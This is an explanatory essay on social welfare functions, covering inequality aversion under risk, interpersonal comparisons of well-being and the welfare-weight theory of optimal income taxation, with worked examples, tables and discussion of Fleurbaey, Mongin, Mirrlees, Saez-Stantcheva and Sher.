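Anyone averse to inequality must decide whether to apply that aversion to people's prospects, meaning their expected utilities before the outcome is known, or to the possible outcomes themselves. Economists call these the ex ante and ex post approaches.

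Judging prospects leads to inconsistent choices over time. Before the toss, Rosa and Sam have equal prospects. Once the coin has landed, her prospect is 1 and his is 0, so another toss would make their prospects equal again, and the same is true after every toss. The economist Peter Hammond used this kind of inconsistency to defend judging outcomes. In 1992 Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that a society may take the past into account, and that one fair toss is enough. Their solution gives up the idea that a decision should depend only on what can still happen.

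*Assessing Risky Social Situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) uses climate change to illustrate a further problem with the approach. Suppose the climate may change in two equally likely ways, one good for Rosa's region and bad for Sam's, and the other the reverse. The table compares this with no change, and with a change that is either equally good or equally bad for both. The figures are utilities, and the three inequality-averse rules use the square root.

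| Rule | No change: always (4, 4) | Opposite fortunes: (9, 0) or (0, 9) | Shared fortunes: (9, 9) or (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Prospects: sum of the roots of expected utilities | 4 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Outcomes: expected sum of the roots | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 4 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The rule for prospects ranks a gamble between (9, 0) and (0, 9) above staying at (4, 4). But the same square-root function scores either outcome of the gamble at 3 and (4, 4) at 4, so society would approve a gamble that it is certain to judge a mistake afterwards.

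The rule for outcomes avoids this but conflicts with the Pareto principle. Both people prefer shared fortunes to no change, because each person's expected utility would be 4.5 instead of 4. No inequality can result, since they win or lose together. The rule still ranks no change above shared fortunes, which is more cautious than either person wants.

### The expected equally distributed equivalent

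Fleurbaey's own rule, in the last row, replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value. For (9, 0), the average square root is 1.5, so the equivalent is 1.5² = 2.25. The rule ranks shared fortunes above no change and no change above opposite fortunes. The other three rules rank shared and opposite fortunes equally.

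He derives the rule from three modest conditions. One prospect is better than another if its outcome is better whatever happens. If everyone shares the same fate in every case, society should rank prospects by their common expected utility. And if there is no risk, a change that benefits everyone is an improvement. We first replace each outcome with the equal distribution that is just as good, which cannot affect the ranking. Everyone then faces the same prospect, so we can rank prospects by their common expected utility.

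Some people object to favoring risks in which everyone shares the same fate, because these could end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Fleurbaey suspects they are thinking of disasters that also endanger later generations. If so, the calculation should include those generations from the start.

His rule still violates the full Pareto principle. Suppose Rosa and Sam are each indifferent between 2 units for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0. If a coin toss will give one of them 4 and the other 0, the rule ranks the certain option higher. Fleurbaey defends this by arguing that they are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the loser would want the certain option. An impartial judge already knows everything relevant about the result, because the only thing left to learn is who gets 4 and who gets 0.

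A rule that uses rank weights, like the Gini function, can respect more of people's own preferences. It follows everyone's expected utilities whenever the order from worst off to best off is the same in every possible outcome.

The largest drawback is losing separability. Suppose Sam has 2 whatever happens, and Rosa can choose between 2 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0. Rosa is indifferent and the choice doesn't affect Sam, but with square roots the gamble scores about 1.71 and the certain option 2. The defence about ignorance doesn't help here, because we learn nothing about how Rosa will fare from Sam's presence.

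It is hard to repair this while keeping any aversion to inequality. Suppose we require that when some people share a risk and nobody else faces any, society follows the expected utility of those who take it. Then:

1. Giving Rosa an even chance of 4.01 or 0.01, while Sam keeps 2, is better than (2, 2), because her expected utility is 2.01.
2. The certain (2, 2) is better than an even chance of (2.99, 2.99) or (0.99, 0.99), where each person's expected utility is 1.99.
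3. So Rosa's gamble must be better than the shared one.

But suppose the same coin decides both gambles. On heads, the shared gamble gives (2.99, 2.99) instead of (4.01, 2), and on tails it gives (0.99, 0.99) instead of (0.01, 2). Someone averse to inequality can easily prefer the equal distribution both times, since the total is only 0.03 lower. The shared gamble is then better whichever way the coin lands, which contradicts the third step. Fleurbaey proves that only weighted sums avoid this kind of conflict. This result is stronger than Harsanyi's because it assumes much less.

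In real life, the people who face no risk are the dead, and under Fleurbaey's rule, how well they lived can affect whether we should take a risk today. According to *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), a rule of his type that ignores the utilities of the dead must either be utilitarian or have a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

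### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries with known probabilities. When people judge the probabilities for themselves, even unanimous agreement can be a poor guide. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a small country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Both groups in the country favour it, but for conflicting reasons. One wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it, while the other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

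Suppose each group has a utility of 1 if it gets the future it hopes for, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 without a bridge. Each puts the chance of its preferred future at 80 per cent, so each has an expected utility of 0.8 with the bridge. But if the real chance that the old life disappears is p, the groups' expected utilities are p and 1 − p, which cannot both be above 0.5. Mongin calls this agreement "spurious unanimity" because the groups support the bridge for incompatible reasons, and he thinks it gives an outside funder no reason to pay for the bridge. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

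In 1995 Mongin considered people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and a society that must have probabilities and utilities of its own. He proved that if society respects unanimous strict preferences, it must adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. He also proved that no rule can satisfy the strong Pareto principle in this case.

In the bridge example, society would add up the two groups' expected utilities to respect both groups' preferences. If the old life disappears, the first group's utilities count for 0.8 and the second group's for 0.2. If it survives, the weights are reversed. Society would then value the same outcome differently depending on which event produced it, so it would have no single utility function.

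Most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle for such cases and keeping the requirement that society be rational. Mongin considers the milder remedy of respecting unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preferences. Some rules without a dictator satisfy this condition, so it avoids the impossibility. Later research lets people hold ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that under a weakened Pareto principle, society's range must consist of mixtures of probabilities from the individual ranges.

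Mongin did not think his remedy was enough, because people can agree on probabilities and still mislead an observer. Suppose an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Rosa and Sam each draw a ball, look at it without showing anyone, and put it back. An observer asks each privately whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd.

Someone who drew a black ball would expect no white balls and would say even. So Rosa and Sam must each have drawn a white one and assumed that the other had not. The observer should conclude that there are two white balls, an even number, although Rosa and Sam both think this unlikely. If they hear each other's answers, they can work this out too and will both change their answer to even. The observer can then safely agree with them.

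## How can the welfare of different people be measured on one scale?

Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. The gap between them was also larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't. The philosophers Greaves and Lederman use these examples to show that any theory of well-being has to make sense of comparing both levels and gains. Few people would dispute either example, but using a welfare function requires comparing people whose lives differ far less.

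Observation alone does not settle how one person's welfare compares with another's. The philosopher Christian List (2002) likens the problem to translating an unknown language, where, as W. V. Quine argued, rival translations can fit everything the speakers do. Likewise, different ways of putting two people's welfare on one scale can fit all the evidence about them. List thinks we can still choose between scales without being arbitrary, either by making a value judgement about which situations matter or by assuming that something observable goes with the same utility in everyone.

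### Whose life would you rather have?

Harsanyi proposed comparing two people's welfare by imagining ourselves in each one's place, with that person's income, health and tastes, and asking which place we would prefer. A preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another is called an extended preference.

An observer's preferences between lotteries can then set the scale. Suppose the observer is indifferent between having Sam's life for certain and an even chance of having Rosa's life or Tess's. Sam's welfare must then be halfway between theirs, so if we put Rosa at 4 and Tess at 10, Sam is at 7. This works only if differences in the utilities derived from the observer's lottery preferences measure differences in welfare, which Sen and Weymark disputed. The resulting scale is also only that observer's.

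Another observer may answer differently. Harsanyi thought that everyone would agree if the description of each life included whatever had caused the person's tastes. Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use Broome's example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement above money, and Neil, who values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves high pay, and Neil would rather be the banker. Learning what caused the academic's and the banker's tastes would not change either preference.

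Greaves and Lederman also show that combining such answers can produce a contradiction. Suppose Rosa could be a minor banker or a celebrated academic, and Sam could be a wealthy banker or an obscure academic. She cares most about money and he cares most about learning, so she would choose banking for herself and he would choose academia. Everybody would rather be the celebrated academic than the obscure one, and the wealthy banker than the minor one. If we respect all these preferences, then:

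1. Rosa is better off as a minor banker than as a celebrated academic, because she prefers it.
2. Rosa as a celebrated academic is better off than Sam as an obscure one, because everyone agrees.
3. Sam is better off as an obscure academic than as a wealthy banker, because he prefers it.
4. Sam as a wealthy banker is better off than Rosa as a minor one, because everyone agrees.

This reasoning is circular, but the circularity disappears if everyone has to accept each person's ranking of their own possible lives. Greaves and Lederman think that ordinary rationality does not require this, and that theories that do require it have serious drawbacks of their own.

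Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, replaces the question of which person someone would rather be. A woman born in 1980 could not have been Cleopatra or Shakespeare, so she would be ranking two impossibilities. Adler would instead ask what she wants for Cleopatra when she cares only about Cleopatra. She cannot care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare the two he would ask her who was better off.

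He suggests, as one plausible rule, that one life is at least as good as another if every well-informed judge thinks so. Olga and Neil disagree, so this rule does not rank the academic's life against the banker's. Adler says it is arguable that there is no fact about well-being where such judges disagree. That may be right, but a welfare function still needs a number for each person. The method also depends on value judgements throughout, because the judges decide what makes a life go well.

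### Converting a life into an income

Sometimes we can tell who is better off without a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when we assess a transfer between two people, it matters whether they agree on who has the better bundle of goods.

When people's preferences differ, economists can convert each person's bundle into money. Money-metric utility is the income a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to be exactly as well off as they are now. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) places it in a family of measures that match each person's indifference curves to a common series of ever larger sets of options. The fractions in the reference-bundle function belong to the same family.

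Suppose, as before, that Rosa likes a bottle of wine as much as a loaf, and Sam likes a bottle as much as three loaves. She has ten loaves and four bottles, and he has six bottles. At reference prices of £1 a loaf and £2 a bottle, Rosa would need £14 to be as well off as she is now, enough for 14 loaves. Sam would need £12, enough for his six bottles, so he counts as worse off. If a bottle costs £4 instead, Rosa still needs £14, but Sam needs £18, enough for 18 loaves, so he counts as better off, even though their tastes and goods haven't changed.

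Each figure describes a person's preferences, but choosing the reference prices is a value judgement when it determines who counts as worse off. Adding up the figures requires the further judgement that a pound at those prices is worth the same to rich and poor. Caradonna and Raines recall that Samuelson, in a 1974 article on the measure, called such sums a "perversion" and warned economists against them.

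Equivalent income extends the method to things people cannot buy. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026) defines it as the income that, combined with reference levels of everything else, a person would consider as good as their actual situation. Suppose Rosa earns £30,000 and has chronic back pain, and would consider £22,000 with full health just as good. If full health is the reference, her equivalent income is £22,000, and the £8,000 difference is the most she would pay to be free of the pain. Sam is healthy and earns £25,000, so by this measure he is better off than Rosa.

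But suppose we make back pain the reference, so that Rosa's equivalent income is £30,000. Sam minds pain less, and an income of only £27,000 would make up for it, so he now counts as worse off than she does. Researchers usually set the reference at the best level, such as full health. Two healthy people with the same income then count as equally well off, whatever their tastes. That is a reasonable principle, but no survey of preferences could show that it is correct.

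### Asking people how satisfied they are

A more direct method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) report that almost 90 per cent of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now do this. Layard and Oparina treat the answers as utilities.

Suppose a policy would raise Rosa's score from 3 to 5 and lower Sam's from 8 to 7. The total rises by 1, so a utilitarian who adds up the scores would approve. But if the step from 7 to 8 represents three times as much welfare as each step between 3 and 5, Sam loses more than Rosa gains. The policy could also lower total welfare if each person's steps are equal in size but Sam's are larger than Rosa's.

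Layard and Oparina cite two tests of whether the steps on the scale are equal. In 2008, Krueger and Schkade found that when people answer the question twice, their answers differ by about the same amount at every point on the scale. This suggests that the steps are equal, provided that people's actual satisfaction fluctuates equally at every level. In 2025, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people give similar answers when they mark a point on a continuous line instead of choosing a whole number, so rounding does little to distort the scores. But someone who gives similar high scores to very different levels of satisfaction might do the same on the line.

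Neither test shows that two people use the scale in the same way. Layard and Oparina admit that comparability is "surely not perfect", but argue that without a good deal of it, scores would not correlate substantially with people's circumstances and behaviour. The correlations are good evidence that the answers have something in common, but weaker evidence about any two people, because individual quirks can average out in a large sample. They also don't rule out consistent differences between groups, such as people in one country avoiding the top scores. Even in Layard and Oparina's own survey, respondents were told to rely on their own understanding of each level.

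This method uses the second of List's routes by assuming that people who give the same answer have the same utility. Unlike the choice of a reference price, this assumption is a claim about the world, so researchers can look for evidence against it. Treating satisfaction as what a society should care about is still a value judgement.

### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens set out in 1999, rescales each person's lottery utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds up everyone's scores for each option. Suppose the figures for Rosa, Sam and Tess in A (1, 9, 14), B (4, 7, 10) and C (6, 6, 6) are lottery utilities, with each person's on a separate, unrelated scale. The table gives their scores with only these three options, and then with a fourth, D (1, 0, 0), added.

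| Option | Scores without D | Total | Scores with D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.33, 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.6, 0.78, 0.71 | 2.09 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.43 | 2.10 |
| D | – | – | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Nobody prefers D to any of the other options, but adding it reverses the order of the others. D is so bad for Sam and Tess that their losses in the move from A to C now cover only part of their range, while Rosa's gain still covers all of hers. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result. A fixed list of everything feasible would remove that power, but people would then have to agree on what is feasible.

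Giving everyone's utility the same range is itself a value judgement. If the options determine whether Rosa gets a life-saving operation and which of two parks Sam lives near, the rule gives Sam's preference for a park as much weight as Rosa's preference for staying alive. The method is appealing because it needs only people's choices among lotteries. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive a different welfare function from the same information, and their axioms also fix the weight on each person's utility.

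### A unit that everyone shares

Caradonna and Raines use a common unit outside people's minds, such as a pound that always adds 1 to everybody's utility. In their simplest case, which economists call quasilinear utility, the unit is an ordinary good such as bread. Suppose Rosa's utility is her number of loaves plus four times the square root of her number of bottles, and Sam's is the same except that the square root is multiplied by eight. If they have one bottle each, three more would add 4 to Rosa's utility and 8 to Sam's. Sam gains twice as much in the sense that he would give up at most eight loaves for the three bottles, while Rosa would give up at most four.

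Evidence could refute the claim that a group's utilities are comparable, because some groups have no common unit, meaning a change that adds 1 to everyone's utility from every starting point. The unit has to be something everybody wants more of. When Rosa and Sam have already divided a fixed stock of goods efficiently, no further change to the division is good for both, so no such change can be the unit. Comparability can also fail because of the numbers we use to represent preferences. If two people have the same preferences but one's utility is the square of the other's, no change adds 1 to both utilities from every starting point.

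A planner who compares only these gains, and otherwise keeps Arrow's conditions, must add up the utilities. Caradonna and Raines's proof of this follows d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 proof, which allowed any utility functions. The proof still works when restricted to comparable ones, because these can take any values at any finite number of states, and it needs only a few states at a time. The new theorem gives a reason for treating the units as comparable, which the 1977 theorem assumed. But it doesn't explain why a planner should ignore who is worse off, so anyone averse to inequality can still reject the sum.

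When a group has several possible common units of welfare, the choice between them can determine the welfare function. Suppose people choose among lotteries over money prizes. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest, everyone's utility has the same range, and adding the utilities gives the relative utilitarian sum. If the unit is an equal percentage increase in the chance of every prize except the lowest, the comparable utilities are logarithms, and adding them ranks lotteries by the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a sufficiently varied group, every common unit is a fixed shift of probability, a proportional change of the second kind, or a mixture of the two. The group's preferences determine which units are possible, but choosing among them is a value judgement.

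In their tax example, with the figures scaled to pounds, Rosa and Sam have £100 each and Tess has £200, and they spend it all on travel and food. The government can raise £4 by taxing travel, which raises its price by 1.7 per cent, or by taxing food, which raises its price by 2.4 per cent. The unit is a 1 per cent increase in everything a household consumes. For a small tax, a household's loss in this unit is the price rise multiplied by the share of its income spent on the good. The money-metric figures use reference prices at which travel costs twice as much as food.

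| Household | Income | Share spent on travel | Loss from travel tax | Loss from food tax | Money-metric utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | £100 | 20% | 0.35% | 1.88% | £111 |
| Sam | £100 | 50% | 0.87% | 1.18% | £133 |
| Tess | £200 | 80% | 1.39% | 0.47% | £333 |

The percentages add up to 2.61 for the travel tax and 3.53 for the food tax, so the planner should tax travel. In money-metric terms, each household's loss is its percentage of the figure in the last column. The travel tax then costs £6.18 in total and the food tax £5.23, so the ranking reverses. Caradonna and Raines call the second calculation incoherent because no common unit underlies its figures.

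The result also depends on the reference prices. With today's prices, the two taxes tie at £4, but with prices that make food twice as expensive as travel, the travel tax is better. Their own unit is open to dispute too, because it treats a 1 per cent improvement as worth the same to Rosa as to Tess, although Tess has twice the income. Someone who thinks that a pound matters equally to everyone, or that Rosa's 1 per cent matters more, can accept their criticism of the money-metric sum and still reject their ranking.

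### Reading comparisons off a society's choices

With all of these methods, economists set the scale first and then apply a welfare function to it. Mononen (2025), in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, instead asks what scale we could infer if we already knew how a society ranks lotteries.

If the society follows Harsanyi's weighted sum, we cannot infer from its rankings how it compares Rosa's welfare with Sam's. Doubling Rosa's weight and halving her utilities leaves every total unchanged, so we cannot tell whether the society gives her extra weight or thinks she gains more. We can infer a comparison if the society instead ranks divisions of 125 loaves by the smaller of their two utilities. Suppose it prefers to give Rosa more bread until she has 100 loaves and Sam has 25, and to give Sam more beyond that point. Then it must regard Rosa with 100 loaves as exactly as well off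 as Sam with 25.

Mononen proves a general version for min-of-means functions, which score a distribution by the lowest of several weighted averages. We can recover the weights and the utilities, up to a common unit and zero point, if every redistribution between people would change social welfare in some situation. A mixture of maximin and the utilitarian average meets this condition unless all the weight is on the average, so he describes utilitarianism as a "knife-edge" case. He leaves open whether the method works for other kinds of welfare function.

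A scale recovered in this way reflects the society's value judgement about who is as well off as whom. Two societies with identical citizens could therefore arrive at different scales without either being wrong about the facts. The method also needs a consistent ranking of every lottery over social states, and no government has written one down.

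## How are welfare functions used to set income taxes?

Any government with an income tax has to decide how much a pound matters to one person compared with another, even if it has no written ranking of social states. If people earned the same whatever the tax, a utilitarian who accepted Dalton's case for equal incomes would tax every pound above the average at 100 per cent. But that tax would leave hardly anyone with a financial reason to work. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, worked out what a government should do about this.

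### Earnings and ability

Suppose Rosa would earn £100 if she worked every available hour, and Tess would earn £200. Each has a utility equal to the logarithm of what she spends plus the logarithm of the share of her time she keeps free. A utilitarian government that knew their abilities would give each of them £75 to spend. It would have Rosa work a quarter of the time and Tess five eighths, so that they earn £25 and £125, which covers the £150 they spend in total. Tess works longer because her time produces more, and she ends up worse off than Rosa.

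But the tax office can see what people earn, not what they could earn. Tess could earn £25 by working an eighth of the time, and the office would then leave her with £75, as it does Rosa. Together they would earn £50 and be entitled to spend £150. A workable tax must therefore leave Tess at least as well off as she would be if she earned the same as Rosa.

In Mirrlees's model everyone has the same utility function, u(x, y), where x is consumption and y is time worked. Caradonna and Raines point out that assuming shared preferences was a common way to avoid the problem of comparing people. People differ in skill, n. Someone with skill n who works for time y earns z = ny, and f(n) describes how common each level of skill is. The government chooses a schedule c(z), the amount that a person earning z can spend, so the tax is z − c(z).

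- The objective is to make W = ∫ G(u(n)) f(n) dn as large as possible, where u(n) is the utility of a person with skill n. G works like the curve g in generalised utilitarian rankings, so the worse off get more weight if it flattens.
- The budget constraint is ∫ x(n) f(n) dn ≤ ∫ z(n) f(n) dn − R. People's total consumption cannot exceed their total earnings minus R, the amount the government needs for other purposes.
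- The incentive constraint is that, for every n, y(n) maximises u(c(ny), y). Everyone chooses how much to work after seeing the schedule.

Without the third part, the solution would look like the £75 plan. According to *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation*, this constraint makes income taxation a "second best" problem, in which the ideal distribution cannot be achieved.

### The rates Mirrlees computed

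Mirrlees solved the problem numerically for the utility function in the example, with a spread of skills based on earnings data from several countries. The table shows the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra pound of earnings that goes in tax, for two of his cases. Welfare is the sum of utilities in the first case and the sum of −e^(−u), which favours the worse off, in the second. The median person earns about 0.16 in his units.

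| Earnings | Sum of utilities | More weight on the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 24% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.30 | 19% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 20% |

The more egalitarian objective leads to higher rates at every level, even though the government needs less revenue for other purposes. But under both objectives the rates are low and fall as earnings rise. Mirrlees had expected his analysis "to provide an argument for high tax rates". Under the utilitarian schedule, people at the 99th percentile of skill consume nearly four times as much as those at the 10th. If the government could observe skill, everyone would consume the same. He concluded that income tax reduces inequality much less effectively than many people had thought.

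The schedules are also close to straight lines, so he conjectured that a flat tax plus a payment to everyone would do almost as well.

These results depend heavily on the spread of skills. When Mirrlees assumed a much wider spread, which he thought unrealistic, the tax rates rose to between 49 and 60 per cent, and about a quarter of the population did no work. He reasoned that when skills are more unequal, the benefits of redistribution are larger relative to the work that the tax discourages.

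### Marginal welfare weights

Economists now usually discuss these trade-offs one pound at a time. A person's marginal welfare weight is the social value of giving that person one more unit of money. It is the slope of W with respect to the person's utility, multiplied by the marginal utility of income:

gᵢ = Wᵢ × MUᵢ.

Lange's "marginal social significance", applied to money, is the gain in social welfare from giving a particular person one more pound. Mirrlees observed that equalizing it across people stops being desirable once the government has to rely on earnings as evidence of ability, because the tax needed to do so would destroy the incentive to do unpleasant work. Under the best income tax, an extra pound therefore still adds more to social welfare when it goes to some people than to others.

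Dividing each weight by the social value of a pound of government revenue makes the weights easier to interpret. A weight of 0.5 then means that giving someone a pound is worth as much as 50p of revenue. Suppose utility is the logarithm of income and the government would spend extra revenue on people with £30,000 a year. A utilitarian would then give someone with £300,000 a weight of 0.1.

### The tax rate on top earners

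Suppose the top tax rate applies to earnings above £100,000, and the people who pay it earn £300,000 on average. The government considers raising the rate from 50 to 51 per cent. This has three effects per top earner:

1. If nobody changes how much they earn, each pays 1 per cent of £200,000, so revenue rises by £2,000.
2. People keep 49p of an extra pound instead of 50p, a fall of 2 per cent. Let e be the elasticity of earnings, the percentage by which earnings fall when the share people keep falls by 1 per cent. If e is 0.25, earnings fall by 0.5 per cent, or £1,500, and the government loses half of that, £750.
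3. The taxpayers are £2,000 worse off. If their weight is g = 0.5, society counts this as a loss of £1,000. The cut in their earnings adds nothing to the loss, because they were already indifferent between their last hour's pay and an hour off.

The gain of £2,000 exceeds the losses of £1,750, so the rate should go up. The best rate is the one at which gains and losses cancel. Let t be the top rate, and let a be the average income of top earners divided by the amount by which it exceeds the threshold, here 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5. Cancelling requires

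Solving 1 − g = a × e × t ÷ (1 − t) for t gives t = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e).

With a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, the best rate is 57 per cent if g = 0.5 and 73 per cent if g = 0. The 73 per cent rate raises the most revenue. Above it, the government collects less and taxpayers are worse off, so a higher rate cannot be best under any welfare function that respects the Pareto principle.

The factual inputs matter as much as the ethical one. If e is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the rate falls to 57 per cent at g = 0 and to 40 per cent at g = 0.5. The simple formula assumes that losing money to tax does not itself make people work more, and that nobody else gains or loses when top earners work less.

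The value of a explains part of the difference from Mirrlees's low rates. He assumed that skills follow a lognormal distribution, in which very high earners become rare so quickly that, as the threshold rises, a keeps growing and the best rate falls towards zero. He also studied a Pareto distribution, in which a settles at a constant, and found that the best rate then settles at a positive level. With the same utility function and a = 1.5 at the top, his result implies a rate of 80 per cent.

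### Utilitarian and maximin schedules

The same reasoning gives a rate at every income. If the government raises the rate in a narrow band around income z, everyone above the band pays a little more, but only people inside it have less reason to earn. The best marginal rate at z is therefore

T′(z) = (1 − Ḡ) ÷ (1 − Ḡ + α·e),

where Ḡ is the average weight of everyone earning more than z. The term α is z multiplied by the density of people at that income and divided by the share of people above it. It is large when a rate rise would discourage many people and collect from few.

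A utilitarian who thinks money has diminishing utility gives every earner some weight, so Ḡ, the average weight on people earning above a given income, starts near 1 and falls as that income rises. Maximin gives weight only to the worst off. If these are people with no earnings, Ḡ is zero at every income above the bottom, and the government should choose the tax schedule that raises the most revenue and pay it out as a grant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's work helped persuade economists to consider maximin when they studied redistribution.

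The figures below are invented, but they show how far apart the two views can be when e is 0.25.

| Income | α | Utilitarian Ḡ | Utilitarian rate | Maximin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.9 | 50% | 91% |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 44% | 67% |
| Top | 1.5 | 0.1 | 71% | 73% |

Utilitarian and maximin welfare functions both give the rich a weight close to zero, and they differ most over the low-paid. A rate of 91 per cent on low earnings means withdrawing benefits almost as fast as people earn. This pays for a larger grant but leaves a cleaner hardly better off than someone with no job. The cleaner's loss counts in a utilitarian function, but it doesn't count under maximin as long as somebody else is worse off.

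### Reading weights off an existing tax system

The formula also works backwards. If we know the top rate and the elasticity, we can find the weight that would make the rate optimal:

g = 1 − a × e × t ÷ (1 − t).

With a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, a top rate of 50 per cent implies a weight of about 0.63. A rate of 80 per cent implies −0.5, which would mean that society is willing to give up revenue to make top earners poorer. A negative weight is a useful warning that a lower rate would benefit both top earners and the treasury. But the implied weight depends on the elasticity. If e is 0.5, the 50 per cent rate implies a weight of 0.25, so economists who use different elasticities can disagree about how much the designers of the same tax cared about the rich.

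It's also doubtful that a tax system expresses anyone's ethical view, since legislators answer to voters and lobbies and may misjudge how people respond to taxes. In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) asked samples of the general population in the United States for their views directly. The weights people expressed were more progressive than those implied by American taxes and transfers, which suggests that the public wants more redistribution than it gets. But they were less progressive than the weights economists often assume.

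### Weights without a welfare function

In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2014; journal version 2016) argue that the standard approach leaves out much of what people care about in taxation. It ignores whether someone earned their income or was lucky, and how much they would have worked without the tax. It also implies fully equalising after-tax incomes when people don't respond to taxes, which many people reject. They add that policymakers usually consider reforms to the existing system rather than maximising an objective.

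They propose to choose the weights directly, without deriving them from any W. To judge a small reform that leaves revenue unchanged, we multiply each person's gain or loss in money by that person's weight and add up the results. A tax system is optimal if no such reform produces a positive total. The formulas above keep their form, with the new weights in place of the old. Weights might depend on any of these:

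- how much tax a person already pays, with a higher weight for those who pay more, which Saez and Stantcheva call libertarian weights;
- whether the person's consumption is below a poverty line;
- how far the person has risen compared with others from the same background.

If incomes are fixed, libertarian weights give the government no reason to equalise them. Taking more tax from Tess than from Rosa raises Tess's weight above Rosa's, so the weights are equal only when both pay the same tax. A mixture of libertarian and utilitarian weights leads to partial redistribution. Any tax system that is optimal in this sense is at least locally efficient, because no small change could help some people without hurting others.

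### Sher's cycle

The economist Itai Sher doubts that this combination of fairness and efficiency is coherent. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher 2024) shows that a series of small tax changes, each judged an improvement using such weights, can lead back to the original policy.

His main example uses libertarian weights and two groups of people with identical abilities, represented here by Rosa and Sam, with the amounts scaled up to pounds. Each would earn £1,000 if there were no tax on extra earnings, and doing that much work is as bad for them as losing £500. If the tax rate on earnings is 100 per cent, neither works. The tax can depend on which group a person belongs to.

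Under policy P, Rosa pays a fixed £500 in tax whatever she earns, while Sam is taxed at 100 per cent, so he earns nothing and pays nothing. Rosa earns £1,000 and keeps £500, but the effort of working is as bad for her as losing £500, so she is exactly as well off as Sam. Policy Q swaps their positions. P′ and Q′ are the same as P and Q, except that Rosa also gives Sam £10.

| Policy | Rosa's tax | Sam's tax | Rosa's net benefit | Sam's net benefit |
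|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | £500 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| P′ | £510 | −£10 | −£10 | £10 |
| Q | £0 | £500 | £0 | £0 |
| Q′ | £10 | £490 | −£10 | £10 |

All four policies raise £500. They compare as follows.

1. P is better than P′. Rosa already pays more tax than Sam, so her weight is higher and taking £10 from her for him is a mistake.
2. Q′ is better than Q, because Sam now pays more and has the higher weight.
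3. P and Q are equally good. The government can move from one to the other gradually, raising Rosa's tax rate while lowering Sam's, and adjusting their fixed charges so that neither ever gains or loses. Halfway along, for example, Rosa might face a rate of 60 per cent and Sam 80 per cent, with total taxes of £320 and £180. Since nobody gains or loses at any step, the weighted total is always zero, whatever the weights.
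4. P′ and Q′ are equally good for the same reason.

So Q′ is better than Q, Q is as good as P, P is better than P′, and P′ is as good as Q′. A government that started at P′ and followed the weights could move to P, an improvement, then to Q, a neutral change, then to Q′, another improvement, and then back to P′, another neutral change.

The cycle arises because Rosa's weight changes between P and Q although her utility does not. Sher proves that if a person's weight stays the same whenever their utility does, the weights come from a welfare function of the form F₁(U₁) + … + Fₙ(Uₙ) and are consistent. If a person's weight can change while their utility does not, he can always construct a cycle of four policies that raise equal revenue, even when everybody faces the same tax schedule. The proof assumes that an extra pound does not change how much people want to work. Poverty weights based on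 consumption have the same problem, since Rosa consumes £500 under P and nothing under Q but is equally well off.

Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their approach has "no social welfare objective primitive that the government maximizes". A defender could add that the weights are only meant for judging small changes to the present system, so it doesn't matter what they imply about distant alternatives. Sher replies that if the present system is not optimal, we have to look at others to find one that is, and that anyone who can say why one person deserves a higher weight than another has implicitly said how the weights would change under other policies. He also shows that the cycles can occur among policies that are arbitrarily close together.

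That seems a sound answer to the claim that weights can replace a welfare function. It is a weaker objection to an official who applies the weights to a single proposed reform and treats the result as one consideration among others. That official only has to avoid using the weights to choose one reform after another in the expectation that this will lead to a better tax system.

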